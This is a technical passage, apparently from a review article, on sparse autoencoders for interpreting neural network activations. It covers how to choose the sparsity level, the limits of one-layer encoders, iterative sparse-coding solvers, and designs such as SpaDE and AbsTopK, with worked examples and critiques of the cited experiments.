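Under TopK with k = 1, the swap reduces the error by 1 when the pair occurs and increases it by 1 when feature 3 occurs, so it lowers the average error whenever the pair is more common than feature 3. With k = 2, separate latents already reconstruct the pair, so the swap doesn't reduce the error. An L1 or L0 penalty always adds to the loss when the second latent is active, but a fixed k favors merging only when k is smaller than the number of active features.

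A wider dictionary would have room for feature 3, but Till pointed out that training might use the extra latents to represent the same pair of features in different proportions. He suggested penalising similar decoder directions. One commenter tried a version of this on a one-layer model with 8,192 latents, and the reconstruction score fell only from 0.846 to 0.828 at a similar L0. This result does not show that the penalty separates merged features.

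### What happens when L0 is wrong

*Sparse but Wrong*, by David Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, tests this on planted dictionaries with perpendicular features. The smaller dictionary has five features in 20 dimensions, each present on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 (the average number of features present per input) is 2. Feature 0 has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which are uncorrelated with one another.

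A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then started another SAE at the correct solution but trained it with an L0 of 1.8. The latents for features 1 to 4 each tilted towards feature 0, but not towards one another. They tilted away from feature 0 instead when the correlation was −0.4, and did not tilt when there was no correlation. Lowering L0 further made the tilt worse, and below 1.7 the latents barely resembled the features.

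Negative correlations could affect many latents in a language model, because most pairs of specific topics rarely appear together. The paper gives the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative component of the Harry Potter feature.

The larger planted dictionary has 50 features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations between features and firing rates that fall from 34.5% to 5%. The paper gives the true L0 as 11, although the stated rates add up to 9.9. SAEs with 50 latents recovered every feature at an L0 of 11. At an L0 of 5, every latent mixed several features, and the latents for the most frequent features were the worst. At an L0 of 18, some latents mixed features, but many were still correct.

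The SAE with an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary, set to the same L0, had an error of 4.88. Researchers usually compare SAE designs by plotting reconstruction error against L0, and the correct dictionary would look worse on such a plot. *The sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion*, a blog post by the same researchers on this experiment, argues that the term "tradeoff" is misleading because a lower L0 changes the dictionary as well as the number of active latents. This also weakens the results above for BatchTopK and JumpReLU, because a smaller error at a low L0 could come from better encoding or from more mixing.

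A two-feature example shows why mixing features is rewarded. Suppose k = 1, feature 1 is present alone on 40% of inputs, and both features are present on another 40%, always at strength 1. The correct dictionary, which has one latent per feature, misses a feature whenever both are present, so its average squared error is 0.4. Tilting the first latent to a 3:2 mixture of the features lowers the error to 0.15. The error falls to zero if the first latent stays on feature 1 and the second points along the diagonal, like the merged latent in Till's argument.

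The paper proves a more general result for TopK SAEs with perpendicular features, matching encoder and decoder weights, and no biases. If some inputs have more than k active features, a small tilt of some latent always lowers the loss, so training will move even an SAE that starts at the correct solution away from it. But the proof predicts a tilt towards any feature that TopK sometimes drops while the latent is active, whether or not the two are correlated. In the experiments, latents did not tilt towards uncorrelated features and tilted away from negatively correlated ones. The decoder bias probably explains the difference, because it can supply the missing feature's average contribution on every input, so the latent only has to account for the part that correlates with its own activation.

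The direction in which L0 changes during training also matters. The SAE still recovered the correct features when L0 started at 20 and fell gradually to 11, but many latents stayed wrong when L0 started at 2 and rose to 11. Too low an L0 therefore seems to trap an SAE in a bad solution, unlike too high an L0.

### A diagnostic that needs no labels

If many latents contain some of the same feature, their decoder directions become more similar. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore average the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of decoder directions:

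c_dec = average of |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)| over all pairs i < j

Suppose several latents have perpendicular directions of their own, but each also has a component of 0.3 along a shared feature. The cosine similarity between any two of them is then 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 instead of 0. On the larger planted dictionary, c_dec was lowest at the true L0. This remained roughly true with the 50 features in only 40 dimensions, where their directions had to overlap.

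An SAE with only 25 latents had its minimum at an L0 of about 7.6, which is the average number of active features among the 25 most frequent. The best L0 therefore depends on the SAE's width as well as on the model. Even at the right L0, the narrow SAE still mixed in some of the features it had no latents for.

Judging SAEs by c_dec assumes that less overlap is better. If a model stores related features along similar directions, a dictionary that captures them will have a higher c_dec than one that leaves them out. Values are therefore comparable only between SAEs of the same width on the same layer, and even then a low value doesn't prove that the directions are right.

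### Results on language models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. They compared c_dec with scores on more than 100 sparse probing tasks, which test how well a few latents can predict a human label. In the Llama layer they tested, c_dec had a clear minimum. In layer 5 of Gemma, it rose sharply at low L0 but was nearly flat over a wide range of higher L0 values. In both layers, c_dec began to rise sharply as L0 fell just below about 200, and probing scores peaked near the same point.

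In layer 12 of Gemma, c_dec was lowest at an L0 of about 200 for BatchTopK and between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU. The two performed similarly at low L0, but JumpReLU was clearly better at probing when L0 was high. The researchers suspect that JumpReLU benefits from having a separate threshold for each latent, because one shared threshold can be too low for some latents and too high for others.

They found a possible sign of this by projecting activation vectors onto the decoder directions. Activations should often have sizeable projections onto a mixed direction, positive or negative, even on unrelated inputs. At an L0 of 10 or 2,000, the projections spread widely around zero. At an L0 of 750, most were closer to zero than at 200, but a separate group of large positive values appeared. Some latents may have become cleaner while others became more mixed, though the histogram alone is not enough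 to confirm that.

Most of the public SAEs they surveyed had an L0 below 100, and they conclude that most SAEs in use are too sparse. The survey covered many models and widths, but the evidence for a best L0 near 200 comes from a few layers of two small models, so the conclusion is plausible but far from established for SAEs in general.

Gao and colleagues' earlier results partly support it. On GPT-2 Small, as k rose, the best single latent for each of 61 labelled tasks predicted the label better at first, then worse. But latents were easier to describe with simple token patterns when k was low. Both findings could be true because a latent for a specific combination, such as "the" in physics text, can be easy to describe even if the model represents the word and the subject separately. Ease of description alone is therefore a poor guide to choosing k.

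No independent reply to *Sparse but Wrong* seems to have appeared. The closest follow-up, *SynthSAEBench*, is by the same two researchers. It tested SAEs with 4,096 latents, at L0 values from 15 to 45, on data with 16,384 overlapping features and a true L0 of 34. Raising L0 made latents detect their features more often when they were present, but also activate more often when they were absent. A well-chosen L0 helps but does not make the latents reliable detectors, since no SAE design scored above about 0.88 on F1, which combines the two kinds of error, while supervised classifiers trained on the same vectors averaged 0.97.

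### Choosing k

Reconstruction error cannot choose k, because it keeps falling as k grows. *Sparse but Wrong* includes a method that adjusts L0 during training to minimise c_dec, but it needed a lot of tuning on real language models. Another design, Top-AFA, picks the number of latents for each input from the length of the activation vector. In the *ClasSAE* comparison it settled at an L0 of 1,184, about three times the level set for the other designs. For now, training several SAEs is the more dependable approach:

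1. Fix the model, layer and dictionary width, then train SAEs at widely spaced values of k, such as 25, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800.
2. Plot c_dec against measured L0 and rule out values on the steep part of the curve at the low end. If the rest of the curve is flat, its exact minimum means little.
3. Compare the remaining SAEs on labelled examples of features that matter for the intended use.
4. If several still look equally good, prefer the higher k, because too low a value damaged every latent in the planted data and too high a value left many intact. For the final run, start above the chosen k and lower it gradually.
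5. Repeat the search after changing the width or layer.

When only one trained SAE is available, the pre-activations just above and below the cut-off can help show whether k is suitable. If k is too low, the largest discarded values will often belong to features that are plainly present, like the 1.2 in the worked example. If k is too high, the smallest values kept will mostly be interference, like the 0.4. Very dense latents also suggest that k is too high, particularly as k approaches the number of dimensions. In GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions, Gao and colleagues found that their measures of latent quality had already worsened at k = 512.

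The same TopK SAE can cut off real features on complicated inputs and admit interference on simple ones. Changing k would then reduce one error but increase the other, while BatchTopK lets the number of active latents vary between inputs. If a BatchTopK SAE cuts off real activations of some latents and admits interference on others, the shared threshold is the likelier cause, and JumpReLU is worth trying because it learns a threshold for each latent.

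## Checking the encoder: why it differs from the decoder and what one layer cannot infer

Adjusting k or a threshold changes which pre-activations are kept, but it cannot correct wrong ones. All five designs compute their pre-activations with a single linear map, so they share the errors that are unavoidable with such a map.

### What an encoder direction has to do

A feature's decoder direction specifies what the feature adds to the activation vector. Its encoder direction has to detect that contribution among those of other features. When features overlap, the best direction for detecting a feature usually differs from its decoder direction.

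Take two unit decoder directions 60° apart, d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.5, 0.87), whose inner product is 0.5. Suppose feature 1 is present with strength 1 and feature 2 is absent. If latent 2's encoder direction equals d₂, its pre-activation is 0.5, and all of that is interference. Subtracting half of d₁ removes the interference, and dividing by 0.75 restores the latent's response to its own feature:

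w₂ = (d₂ − 0.5d₁)/0.75 = (0, 1.15)

Now w₂·d₁ = 0 and w₂·d₂ = 1, so latent 2's pre-activation equals the strength of feature 2, however strong feature 1 is.

The corrected direction has a length of about 1.15 and lies 30° away from d₂. The extra length amplifies any noise in x by 15%, and this amplification grows quickly with overlap. When the inner product is c, the corrected length is 1/√(1 − c²), which is 2.3 for c = 0.9 and 7.1 for c = 0.99.

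The correction therefore helps only if feature 1 is common enough. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 in every direction, and feature 1 always has strength 1 when present. Without the correction, latent 2's mean squared error is 0.04 from noise, plus 0.25 times the share of inputs that contain feature 1. With the correction, it is 0.053, which is lower only if feature 1 is present in more than about 5% of inputs. Trained encoder directions thus depend on how often features occur as well as the angles between them, so a large angle between a latent's encoder and decoder directions is not in itself a fault. When the two directions differ, someone adding a feature to a model's activations should use the decoder direction.

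A third feature spoils the correction. Let d₃ point 120° from d₁ and 60° from d₂. The original encoder direction for latent 2 picks up half of feature 3's strength, but the corrected one picks up all of it, because w₂·d₃ = 1. In two dimensions, making w₂ perpendicular to d₁ fixes its direction, so it can't also be perpendicular to d₃.

The same problem arises in any dictionary with more latents than dimensions. For every latent to respond only to its own feature, the matrix WD would have to be the m × m identity, which has rank m. But WD passes through only n dimensions, so its rank is at most n.

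The unavoidable interference can still be small on average. If every latent responds correctly to its own feature, the root-mean-square interference between pairs is at least

√((m − n)/(n(m − 1)))

This follows because the squared trace of a matrix cannot exceed its rank times the sum of its squared entries. For 4,096 latents in 512 dimensions, the bound is about 0.04 per unit of strength. Most pairs could therefore cause little error, and the serious errors would come from directions that overlap strongly and are active together.

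### The amortization gap theorem

Sparse coding escapes this limit because it chooses a code for each input separately. For a fixed dictionary, the amortization gap is the average of

L(x, encoder's code) − L(x, best code)

over inputs, where L can be the squared error at a fixed L0 or the squared error plus a sparsity penalty. As *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) points out, the gap is zero only if the encoder is both expressive enough and trained well enough to return an optimal code for every activation vector.

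More training cannot make a one-layer encoder expressive enough. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that its gap must be above zero under three conditions:

- Each input contains at most K of N features, where K is at least 2, and any such combination can occur.
- A linear map compresses the N features into M dimensions, with M smaller than N but at least K log(N/K). The map also has the restricted isometry property, which means that it roughly preserves the lengths of sparse codes, so that different codes remain distinguishable.
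- The encoder is one linear map followed by a fixed nonlinear function.

Under the second condition, a method that optimises each code separately could in principle recover the features, so any failure comes from the encoder.

The proof is short if all strengths are positive. Suppose one input contains only feature 1, and a second input is the same but with feature 2 added. Latent 1 should have the same value on both inputs, because the strength of feature 1 has not changed. The latent is active on both, so its value is its pre-activation, which is linear in x. The value can stay the same only if w₁·d₂ = 0. The same argument applies to every pair of features, so each encoder direction must be perpendicular to every decoder direction except its own. WD would then have rank N, but its rank is at most M.

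O'Neill and colleagues prove the theorem for a ReLU encoder without biases and state that the proof extends to encoders with biases. The argument above needs only that an active latent's value is linear in x, apart from a constant. This is true of all five designs, so the theorem applies whichever activation function is used. But the theorem concerns exact values. It does not quantify the gap or rule out an encoder that activates exactly the right latents.

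The smallest case has three features in two dimensions, with at most two active at once. O'Neill and colleagues use it to illustrate the theorem. Suppose the directions point at 0°, 120° and 240°, and the encoder equals the decoder. If features 1 and 2 have strengths a and b, the pre-activations are

a − b/2, b − a/2 and −(a + b)/2

When only one feature is present, a ReLU gives the correct code because all the interference is negative. With a = b = 1, the correct two latents are active, but each has a value of 0.5 instead of 1. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, the second latent's pre-activation is −0.1, so the ReLU sets it to zero even though its feature is present.

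Sparse coding recovers both features exactly in this example. Every input lies between two neighbouring directions, and only that pair can reconstruct it with non-negative strengths. If strengths could be negative, any two of the three directions could reconstruct any input, so there would be no unique code to recover.

Earlier proofs that one-layer autoencoders can recover sparse codes do not contradict the theorem. O'Neill and colleagues explain that these proofs assume the encoder weights start close to the true dictionary and the codes come from a suitable random distribution. Under those assumptions, the recovered codes are approximately correct with high probability, whereas the theorem concerns exact recovery of every allowed code. *Autoencoders Learn Generative Linear Models*, for instance, guarantees that the right latents are positive when every strength exceeds a bound on the interference.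 The code (0.5, 0.5, 0) in the example above meets that standard, even though both positive values are wrong.

### Measuring the gap with known features

To see how much the gap matters, O'Neill and colleagues built planted dictionaries with 16 features in 8 dimensions and 3 features active on each input. They compared four ways of computing codes:

- an ordinary one-layer SAE encoder
- a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which has at least one hidden layer between its input and the code
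- sparse coding, which optimises the codes and the dictionary directly
- an SAE whose encoder is replaced, after training, by an optimisation for each input

Each method's score was the average absolute correlation between its latents and the true features paired with them, so a perfect method would score 1.

| What the method was given | Scores for the codes |
|---|---|
| The true codes, as training targets | The widest MLP scored about 0.1 higher than the one-layer encoder |
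| The true dictionary | MLPs scored nearly 10% higher than the one-layer encoder; optimising each input scored highest |
| Neither | Sparse coding scored over 10% higher than the other three, which were roughly level |

The first two rows isolate the encoder and confirm that limiting it to one layer hurts performance. In a larger version of the first test, with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions and 20 active, the MLPs' lead was slightly bigger. However, the feature strengths came from a normal distribution centred on zero, so about half were negative. Neither a one-layer encoder nor an MLP can output negative values if it ends in a ReLU, which may have lowered both scores for reasons unrelated to depth.

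The last row, which uses the dictionary the SAE learned, is closest to how people use SAEs. Optimising the codes gave little advantage there, though it helped when the dictionary was correct. O'Neill and colleagues caution that their optimiser was simple, so the results may understate what the method can do.

Better codes also take more compute. By the paper's formulas, one input in the 16-feature problem takes 528 operations with the SAE, about 12,800 with an MLP that has 256 hidden units, and about 70,500 with 100 steps of optimisation. In a large SAE, one optimisation step takes about as much compute as a pass through the encoder and decoder. MLPs can look more favourable when compared on total training compute. When the true codes were available, every MLP overtook the SAE's final score at about the same total compute, regardless of width.

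O'Neill and colleagues then trained three encoders on layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, using 406 million tokens and dictionaries of 16,896 latents. GPT-4o explained 500 latents from each encoder, and a second instance used each explanation to predict which examples would activate the latent.

| Encoder | Normalised squared error | L0 | Dead latents | Median explanation score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer with ReLU | 0.061 | 35.7 | 11% | about 0.6 |
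| MLP with one hidden layer | 0.055 | 31.1 | 22% | 0.83 |
| Iterative sparse coding, 100 steps | 0.070 | about 18.6 | none | about 0.6 |

The MLP clearly reconstructed better than the one-layer encoder, with a lower error and fewer latents. Sparse coding is harder to compare, because its error was higher but its L0 was little more than half as large. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that an interpretable SAE does not need a simple encoder. The scores support this for strong activations, since GPT-4o based its explanations on each latent's ten strongest activations. They do not show whether GPT-2 uses the features detected by the MLP.

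### Replacing the encoder on a frozen dictionary

If the encoder were the main problem, replacing it after training should bring a large improvement. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested this on planted dictionaries with 50 to 10,000 features. They froze each SAE's dictionary and computed new codes with FISTA, a fast iterative algorithm for sparse coding with an L1 penalty. Their test inputs combined features in ways that never occurred in training.

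On most SAE dictionaries, FISTA scored about as well as the original encoder, with correlations of roughly 0.15 to 0.4. With the true dictionary, FISTA scored at least 0.95 on familiar combinations at every size. A third method, which learned its own dictionary by alternating FISTA with dictionary updates, scored about 0.75 to 0.95 on smaller problems but only about 0.3 with 10,000 features. Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is the learned dictionary rather than the encoder.

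The choice of penalty weight explains only part of this result. FISTA used a weight 1,000 times the one in SAE training, so the test was repeated over a wide range of weights. With 5,000 features, the best weight raised the score for ReLU and JumpReLU dictionaries from about 0.25 to 0.4, still far below the score with the true dictionary.

A bigger concern is how the SAEs were trained. In the problem with 100 features, 10 were active on each input, but the ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs activated about 90% of their latents. *Sparse but Wrong* found that a badly chosen L0 can damage the dictionary, so these SAEs are weak evidence about well-tuned ones.

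TopK provides a fairer test because it activated the right number of latents, but its results depended on the number of features. With 100 features, its decoder directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones, but only 49% of the latents its encoder activated were correct. FISTA scored about 0.87 with this dictionary, even on new combinations. In a separate test at the same size, the TopK encoder scored only 0.35 to 0.45 on familiar combinations. At this size, the encoder was clearly weaker than the decoder. With 5,000 features, the SAEs' directions were mostly wrong and only 3% of the latents that TopK activated were correct, so a better encoder could have helped little.

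These results agree with those of O'Neill and colleagues more than the two papers' conclusions suggest. Both papers found that optimising the codes helps when the dictionary is good and does little when it is poor. An encoder can also cause a poor dictionary, because the decoder learns only from the codes the encoder produces during training. When O'Neill and colleagues trained everything together, the MLPs and sparse coding learned dictionaries that scored roughly 10% higher than the one-layer SAE's. Replacing the encoder after training cannot recover that loss. But the encoder cannot fully explain poor dictionaries, because alternating dictionary learning, which uses no trained encoder, also failed on the largest problems.

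An SAE's dictionary can still be a good starting point for the alternating method. With 100 features, the method reached a score of 0.94 within 5 rounds starting from a TopK dictionary, but needed about 50 rounds starting from a random one.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also compared the methods on labelled text by training a classifier on each method's codes. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the classifiers' average accuracy was 95.8% with the alternating method, 94.6% with a TopK SAE and 95.6% with the raw activations. The alternating method learned its own dictionary, so its advantage over the TopK SAE could come from better directions, better codes or both.

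### Encoders that take several steps

Matching pursuit is an older sparse coding algorithm that builds a code one latent at a time. It finds the decoder direction that best matches the input, records that latent's value and subtracts its contribution. It then repeats the search on the remainder, so the part of the input that the first latent reconstructed can no longer activate the second.

In the earlier example of two directions 60° apart, suppose the features have strengths 1 and 0.8. A one-layer encoder equal to the decoder gives values of 1.4 and 1.3. Matching pursuit gives the first latent the same value, 1.4, but it subtracts that latent's contribution before computing the second, which gets 0.6. Orthogonal matching pursuit also refits the values of all the latents chosen so far at each step, and it recovers 1 and 0.8 exactly. The squared reconstruction errors are 0.61, 0.12 and 0,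 respectively. If only feature 1 is present, both pursuit methods reconstruct the input exactly using only latent 1.

In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) use matching pursuit as an SAE's encoder and train the dictionary through its steps. On four image models, including CLIP and DINOv2, their SAE explained more variance than the standard designs at similar sparsity. Its latents overlapped more across the whole dictionary, but those active on the same input overlapped less. A user can change the number of steps after training because an extra step never increases the error, whereas changing k in a trained TopK SAE can make reconstruction worse.

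They also planted a small hierarchy of 20 concepts, in which three of the parents had three children each. ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs tilted the children's directions towards their parents'. The matching pursuit SAE recovered both levels when the overlap between siblings was low or moderate, but not when it was high.

Costa and colleagues do not claim that their design is better in general. It assumes that a model's features can be extracted one after another, and a poor first choice affects every later step. Its better reconstruction is also weak evidence of better features, since an encoder with access to what remains unexplained should reconstruct more with the same number of latents.

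Other multi-step methods can correct early mistakes. FISTA adjusts every latent at every step, so it can switch a latent off again, but according to Barin-Pacela and colleagues it usually needs 100 to 300 steps. LISTA turns the steps into layers of a network with trained weights and needs only about 10 to 20. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) cites the original LISTA work as a reason to doubt ordinary SAE encoders, because that work needed a specialised recurrent network to predict good sparse codes, even with solved examples to train on.

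Any trained encoder, however deep, depends on the feature combinations in its training data. Barin-Pacela and colleagues showed this with three features in two dimensions. The training data paired feature 1 with 2 and feature 2 with 3, while the test data paired 1 with 3. An SAE encoder with an extra layer of 256 units recovered the training combinations almost perfectly, but it assigned every input with the new pair to a combination from training. Sparse coding recovered the new pair because it uses only the input and the dictionary.

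### Whether the model could use what a stronger encoder finds

Bricken and colleagues' objection to stronger algorithms, that they might recover features the model cannot access, applies to all of these encoders.

O'Neill and colleagues reply that a layer's activations result from many rounds of attention and feed-forward computation, so a one-layer encoder is too restrictive. But the objection is about how later layers use the activation vector, not how the model produced it. A better reply is that later layers also work in sequence. One layer can extract part of the information and write a result that the next layer uses, much as each step of matching pursuit works on what the previous steps left over. This argument is strongest for early layers and weakest near the output, where few layers remain.

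Barin-Pacela and colleagues calculate that if a model had a million features with 100 active at once, reading them linearly would take about 20,000 dimensions, while nonlinear recovery would take about 920. Both figures leave out constant factors. A typical layer with 4,096 dimensions falls between them, so such a model would have to read some features nonlinearly or have fewer features, and the calculation does not show which.

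The objection applies more strongly to training with a powerful encoder than to using one afterwards, because during training the encoder influences which directions the dictionary contains. Once the dictionary is frozen, a solver can only combine the existing directions differently, and one can test whether the new combinations affect the model's output. Gao and colleagues' re-optimised values improved the language model's predictions, so the encoder had missed at least some information that the model used.

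### How to check a trained SAE

The check compares an SAE's own codes with codes that a solver finds using the same dictionary.

1. Freeze the dictionary and the decoder bias. Encode a few thousand activation vectors that were not in the training data, and record the active latents and the squared error for each.
2. Keep the same active latents, but refit their values to minimise the squared error without letting any become negative.
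3. Discard the encoder's codes and re-solve each input from scratch, for example with orthogonal matching pursuit. Allow exactly as many active latents as the encoder used on that input, and again keep the values non-negative.
4. Compare the three errors, and calculate what share of the active latents the encoder and the solver have in common.
5. Run the model on each set of reconstructions and compare its prediction loss.

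The encoder and solver have to be compared at equal L0, because extra latents reduce the error even if the encoder was working well. If the solver uses an L1 penalty, its penalty weight should be set to match the encoder's L0, and its values should be refitted afterwards, since shrinkage would otherwise make the solver look worse than it is. The selection rule also affects the comparison. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, Mendoza-Smith (2026) selects the direction with the largest positive match, not the largest absolute match, to follow TopK's convention.

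The pattern of results suggests where the error comes from:

| Refitting the values | Re-solving the codes | Active latents | Likely source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much lower error | Little further gain | Mostly the same | Interference or shrinkage in the encoder's values |
| Little gain | Much lower error | Often different | The encoder's choice of latents |
| Little gain | Little gain | Often different | A dictionary that allows several equally good codes |
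| Little gain | Little gain | Mostly the same | The dictionary's directions, or too low an L0 |

Orthogonal matching pursuit is greedy, so it does not always find the best code. Any improvement it finds over the encoder is therefore a lower bound on the gap, and a small improvement does not prove that the encoder is close to optimal. The algorithm is guaranteed to find the right latents only under strict conditions. Mendoza-Smith proves that it does so for certain dictionaries with few non-zero entries, but notes that the proof does not guarantee this for the SAEs in the paper's own experiments.

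When the encoder and the solver activate different latents but have similar reconstruction errors, the solver's answer is no more trustworthy than the encoder's, because several codes can reconstruct an input equally well. The vector (2.2, 1.6) in the first worked example is one such input.

Nelson and colleagues prove that this ambiguity can affect a whole SAE. For some dictionaries, any continuous sparse encoder that uses every latent has an equally accurate alternative that activates different latents on some inputs. They suggest testing whether the directions active on pairs of real inputs roughly preserve the lengths of codes. This test applies the restricted isometry property only to combinations of directions that the SAE uses. If those directions pass, a disagreement between encoder and solver is more likely to be an encoder error.

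A solver can reconstruct inputs well from the wrong dictionary, so a low error after re-solving does not show that the directions are correct. On a planted dictionary, running the solver again with the true directions can show whether the learned ones are at fault. If its codes match the true features with the true directions but not with the learned ones, the learned dictionary is wrong, and a better encoder added after training will not fix it.

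## Concepts that break the assumptions: what each design recovered and missed

A learned dictionary can also be wrong because the model's features do not have the shape the SAE assumes. A concept may lie between others, vary in dozens of dimensions, extend in both directions from zero, or follow a curve. Researchers have tested SAEs on each of these cases, often with planted data so that they knew the right answer.

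### Concepts that no flat boundary separates

A latent with a half-space receptive field cannot isolate a cluster that lies between other clusters. Hindupur and colleagues tested this in two dimensions with Gaussian clusters at different distances from the origin. A flat boundary could separate the distant clusters but not the near ones. They trained SAEs at a range of sparsity levels and scored each latent by F1, which is 1 only if the latent is active on every point in one cluster and nowhere else.

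ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 on a separable cluster but never more than about 0.5 on one that was not separable. If the clusters are equally large, a latent that is active on all of the target cluster and all of two others scores 0.5, because only a third of its activations are correct. In both designs, points from three clusters had such similar codes that a clustering algorithm grouped them together, which fits this explanation.

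TopK has more flexible receptive fields but did only slightly better. Its best latent picked out the separable cluster quite well, but its top five latents together scored poorly on both kinds of cluster.

Hindupur and colleagues also tested SpaDE, a design they built to handle such clusters. It replaces the encoder's linear map with distances. Each latent has a prototype wᵢ, which is a point in activation space, and a pre-activation of

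−λ‖x − wᵢ‖²

so the latents with the nearest prototypes have the highest pre-activations. The activation function, sparsemax, returns the nearest code whose entries are non-negative and add up to 1. It subtracts the same number from every pre-activation and sets negative results to zero.

Suppose weak, medium and strong sentiment have prototypes at 1, 2 and 3 on a line, and an input lies at 2.1. With λ = 1, the pre-activations are −1.21, −0.01 and −0.81. Adding 0.91 to each and setting the negative result to zero gives the code (0, 0.9, 0.1). With λ = 2, the code is (0, 1, 0), and the medium latent is active only for inputs between 1.25 and 2.75.

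SpaDE's training penalty, Σ zᵢ‖x − wᵢ‖², pulls each prototype towards the inputs that activate it. In the two-dimensional test, SpaDE had latents that scored 1 on both kinds of cluster, but its codes also split one cluster into two groups, so some latents were more specialised than the data required.

The same comparison on trained networks gave similar results. Hindupur and colleagues trained small transformers on sentences from an artificial English grammar and treated parts of speech as the concepts. SpaDE's best latents had a perfect F1 score. ReLU and JumpReLU scored lower, and the sparsity level that worked best differed between parts of speech. SpaDE also had the highest scores on activations from the vision model DINOv2 for photographs of ten kinds of object, with perfect scores for French horns and petrol pumps.

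These scores measure how well a single latent captures each concept, but two half-space latents can together isolate a cluster that neither can isolate alone. In the DINOv2 test, the full codes of all four SAEs distinguished the classes well, even where no single latent did.

As Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge, the tests also suit SpaDE because the concepts were mutually exclusive. Every input belonged to one cluster, one part of speech or one class. SpaDE's latent values must add up to 1, so two features present at full strength cannot both have a value of 1. The experiments therefore show that SpaDE finds clusters well, but not how well it separates features that add together, and separating such features is the main reason for using an SAE. The DINOv2 SAEs also had only 200 latents, fewer than the 768 dimensions of the activation vectors.

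SpaDE, too, makes a geometric assumption, that concepts are separated by Euclidean distance. Hindupur and colleagues warn that its latents may mix concepts when this is false. They present SpaDE as an example of designing for known geometry rather than as the best SAE.

### Concepts with different numbers of dimensions

Hindupur and colleagues tested TopK's assumption that every concept varies in about k dimensions by placing five clusters in a 128-dimensional space. The clusters varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. Each cluster varied equally in all of its dimensions, and the clusters had similar total variances.

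TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's dimension. For example, the six-dimensional cluster needed a k of about 8. A k that suited the low-dimensional clusters left large errors on the high-dimensional ones. ReLU, JumpReLU and SpaDE varied the number of latents by cluster, and explained 80% of the variance for nearly every cluster at nearly every setting. At one setting, the number of latents SpaDE used almost matched each cluster's dimension.

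Counting dimensions does not fully explain TopK's result. Suppose the dictionary has two opposite latents for each dimension of a cluster, one for each sign. In a Gaussian cluster, about 32% of an input's coordinates are more than one standard deviation from the mean, and they carry about 80% of the variance. Keeping only those coordinates would need a k of about a third of the cluster's dimension, plus one or two latents for its centre. The trained SAEs did not learn such a code, perhaps because they had too few latents (separate pairs for all five clusters would take 476) or because latents for different clusters interfered.

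When the adaptive designs ReLU and JumpReLU used many latents per input, some of those latents were active on several clusters. This mixing disappeared at sparser settings, and it did not occur in SpaDE at either setting.

The parts of speech in the grammar model also had different dimensions, and TopK needed a different k for each to bring its error below 5%. An SAE with a low average error can therefore still reconstruct some concepts badly. Computing the error separately for each labelled concept would reveal this.

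These tests did not include BatchTopK, which allocates latents by the size of their pre-activations, not by the dimension of the concept. If each cluster has a total variance of 1 and two opposite latents per dimension, and the cluster centres are ignored, a shared threshold of 0.1 leaves about 5 latents active on an input from the 6-dimensional cluster and 33 on one from the 126-dimensional cluster. Raising the threshold to 0.25 reverses the order, to about 3 and 0.6, because the larger cluster spreads the same variance over many small coordinates. BatchTopK should therefore activate more latents for higher-dimensional concepts only if k is high enough to keep the threshold low. JumpReLU with equal thresholds should also need a low threshold to do this.

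### Two-sided concepts

A non-negative SAE needs two latents with opposite directions to represent an axis such as gender, a workaround that *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* calls sign splitting. Sign splitting takes an extra latent per axis, and readers of the dictionary have to notice that the two entries belong together. An SAE that learns only one of the two latents misses half of the axis.

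Zhu and colleagues designed AbsTopK, which ranks pre-activations by absolute value, to avoid this. For pre-activations of 2, −3 and 0.5 with k = 1, TopK returns (2, 0, 0) and AbsTopK returns (0, −3, 0). In one of their examples, a single latent was positive on "man" and negative on "woman" in otherwise identical sentences.

They compared AbsTopK, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs on GPT-2 Small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B, setting k to about a tenth of the activation vector's dimension. AbsTopK usually had the lowest reconstruction error and did the least damage to the model's predictions. They also ran six benchmark tasks at two layers of each model. Of these 48 comparisons, AbsTopK came first in 40, tied for first in one and lost seven. One loss was in finding labelled concepts at layer 20 of Qwen3-4B, where AbsTopK scored 0.81 and TopK scored 0.84. AbsTopK therefore has a large lead, but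 it does not win across the entire suite as they claim.

AbsTopK's clearest gains came on the task of removing an unwanted association, such as a link between gender and profession, from a classifier. Averaged over the eight layers, AbsTopK scored 0.25, JumpReLU 0.21 and TopK 0.19. Part of this advantage may come from how latents are counted, since removing one signed latent removes both ends of the gender axis, while a non-negative SAE has to remove two.

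Zhu and colleagues also used latents to steer models towards refusing harmful requests. At layer 18 of Qwen3-4B, steering with AbsTopK raised the score on HarmBench, a safety benchmark, from 17.0 to 81.3, while the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.3 to 75.9. This roughly matched steering with a direction computed from labelled examples, which gave 80.6 and 75.8. Across the four layers tested, the labelled direction did better on HarmBench at three, and AbsTopK did at least as well on MMLU at all four.

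The comparison with JumpReLU is less convincing. The JumpReLU SAEs used the original narrow bandwidth and were trained on only about 123 million activation vectors, so their thresholds may have barely changed during training. To compare sparsity levels, Zhu and colleagues also adjusted the thresholds by hand instead of training a new SAE for each level.

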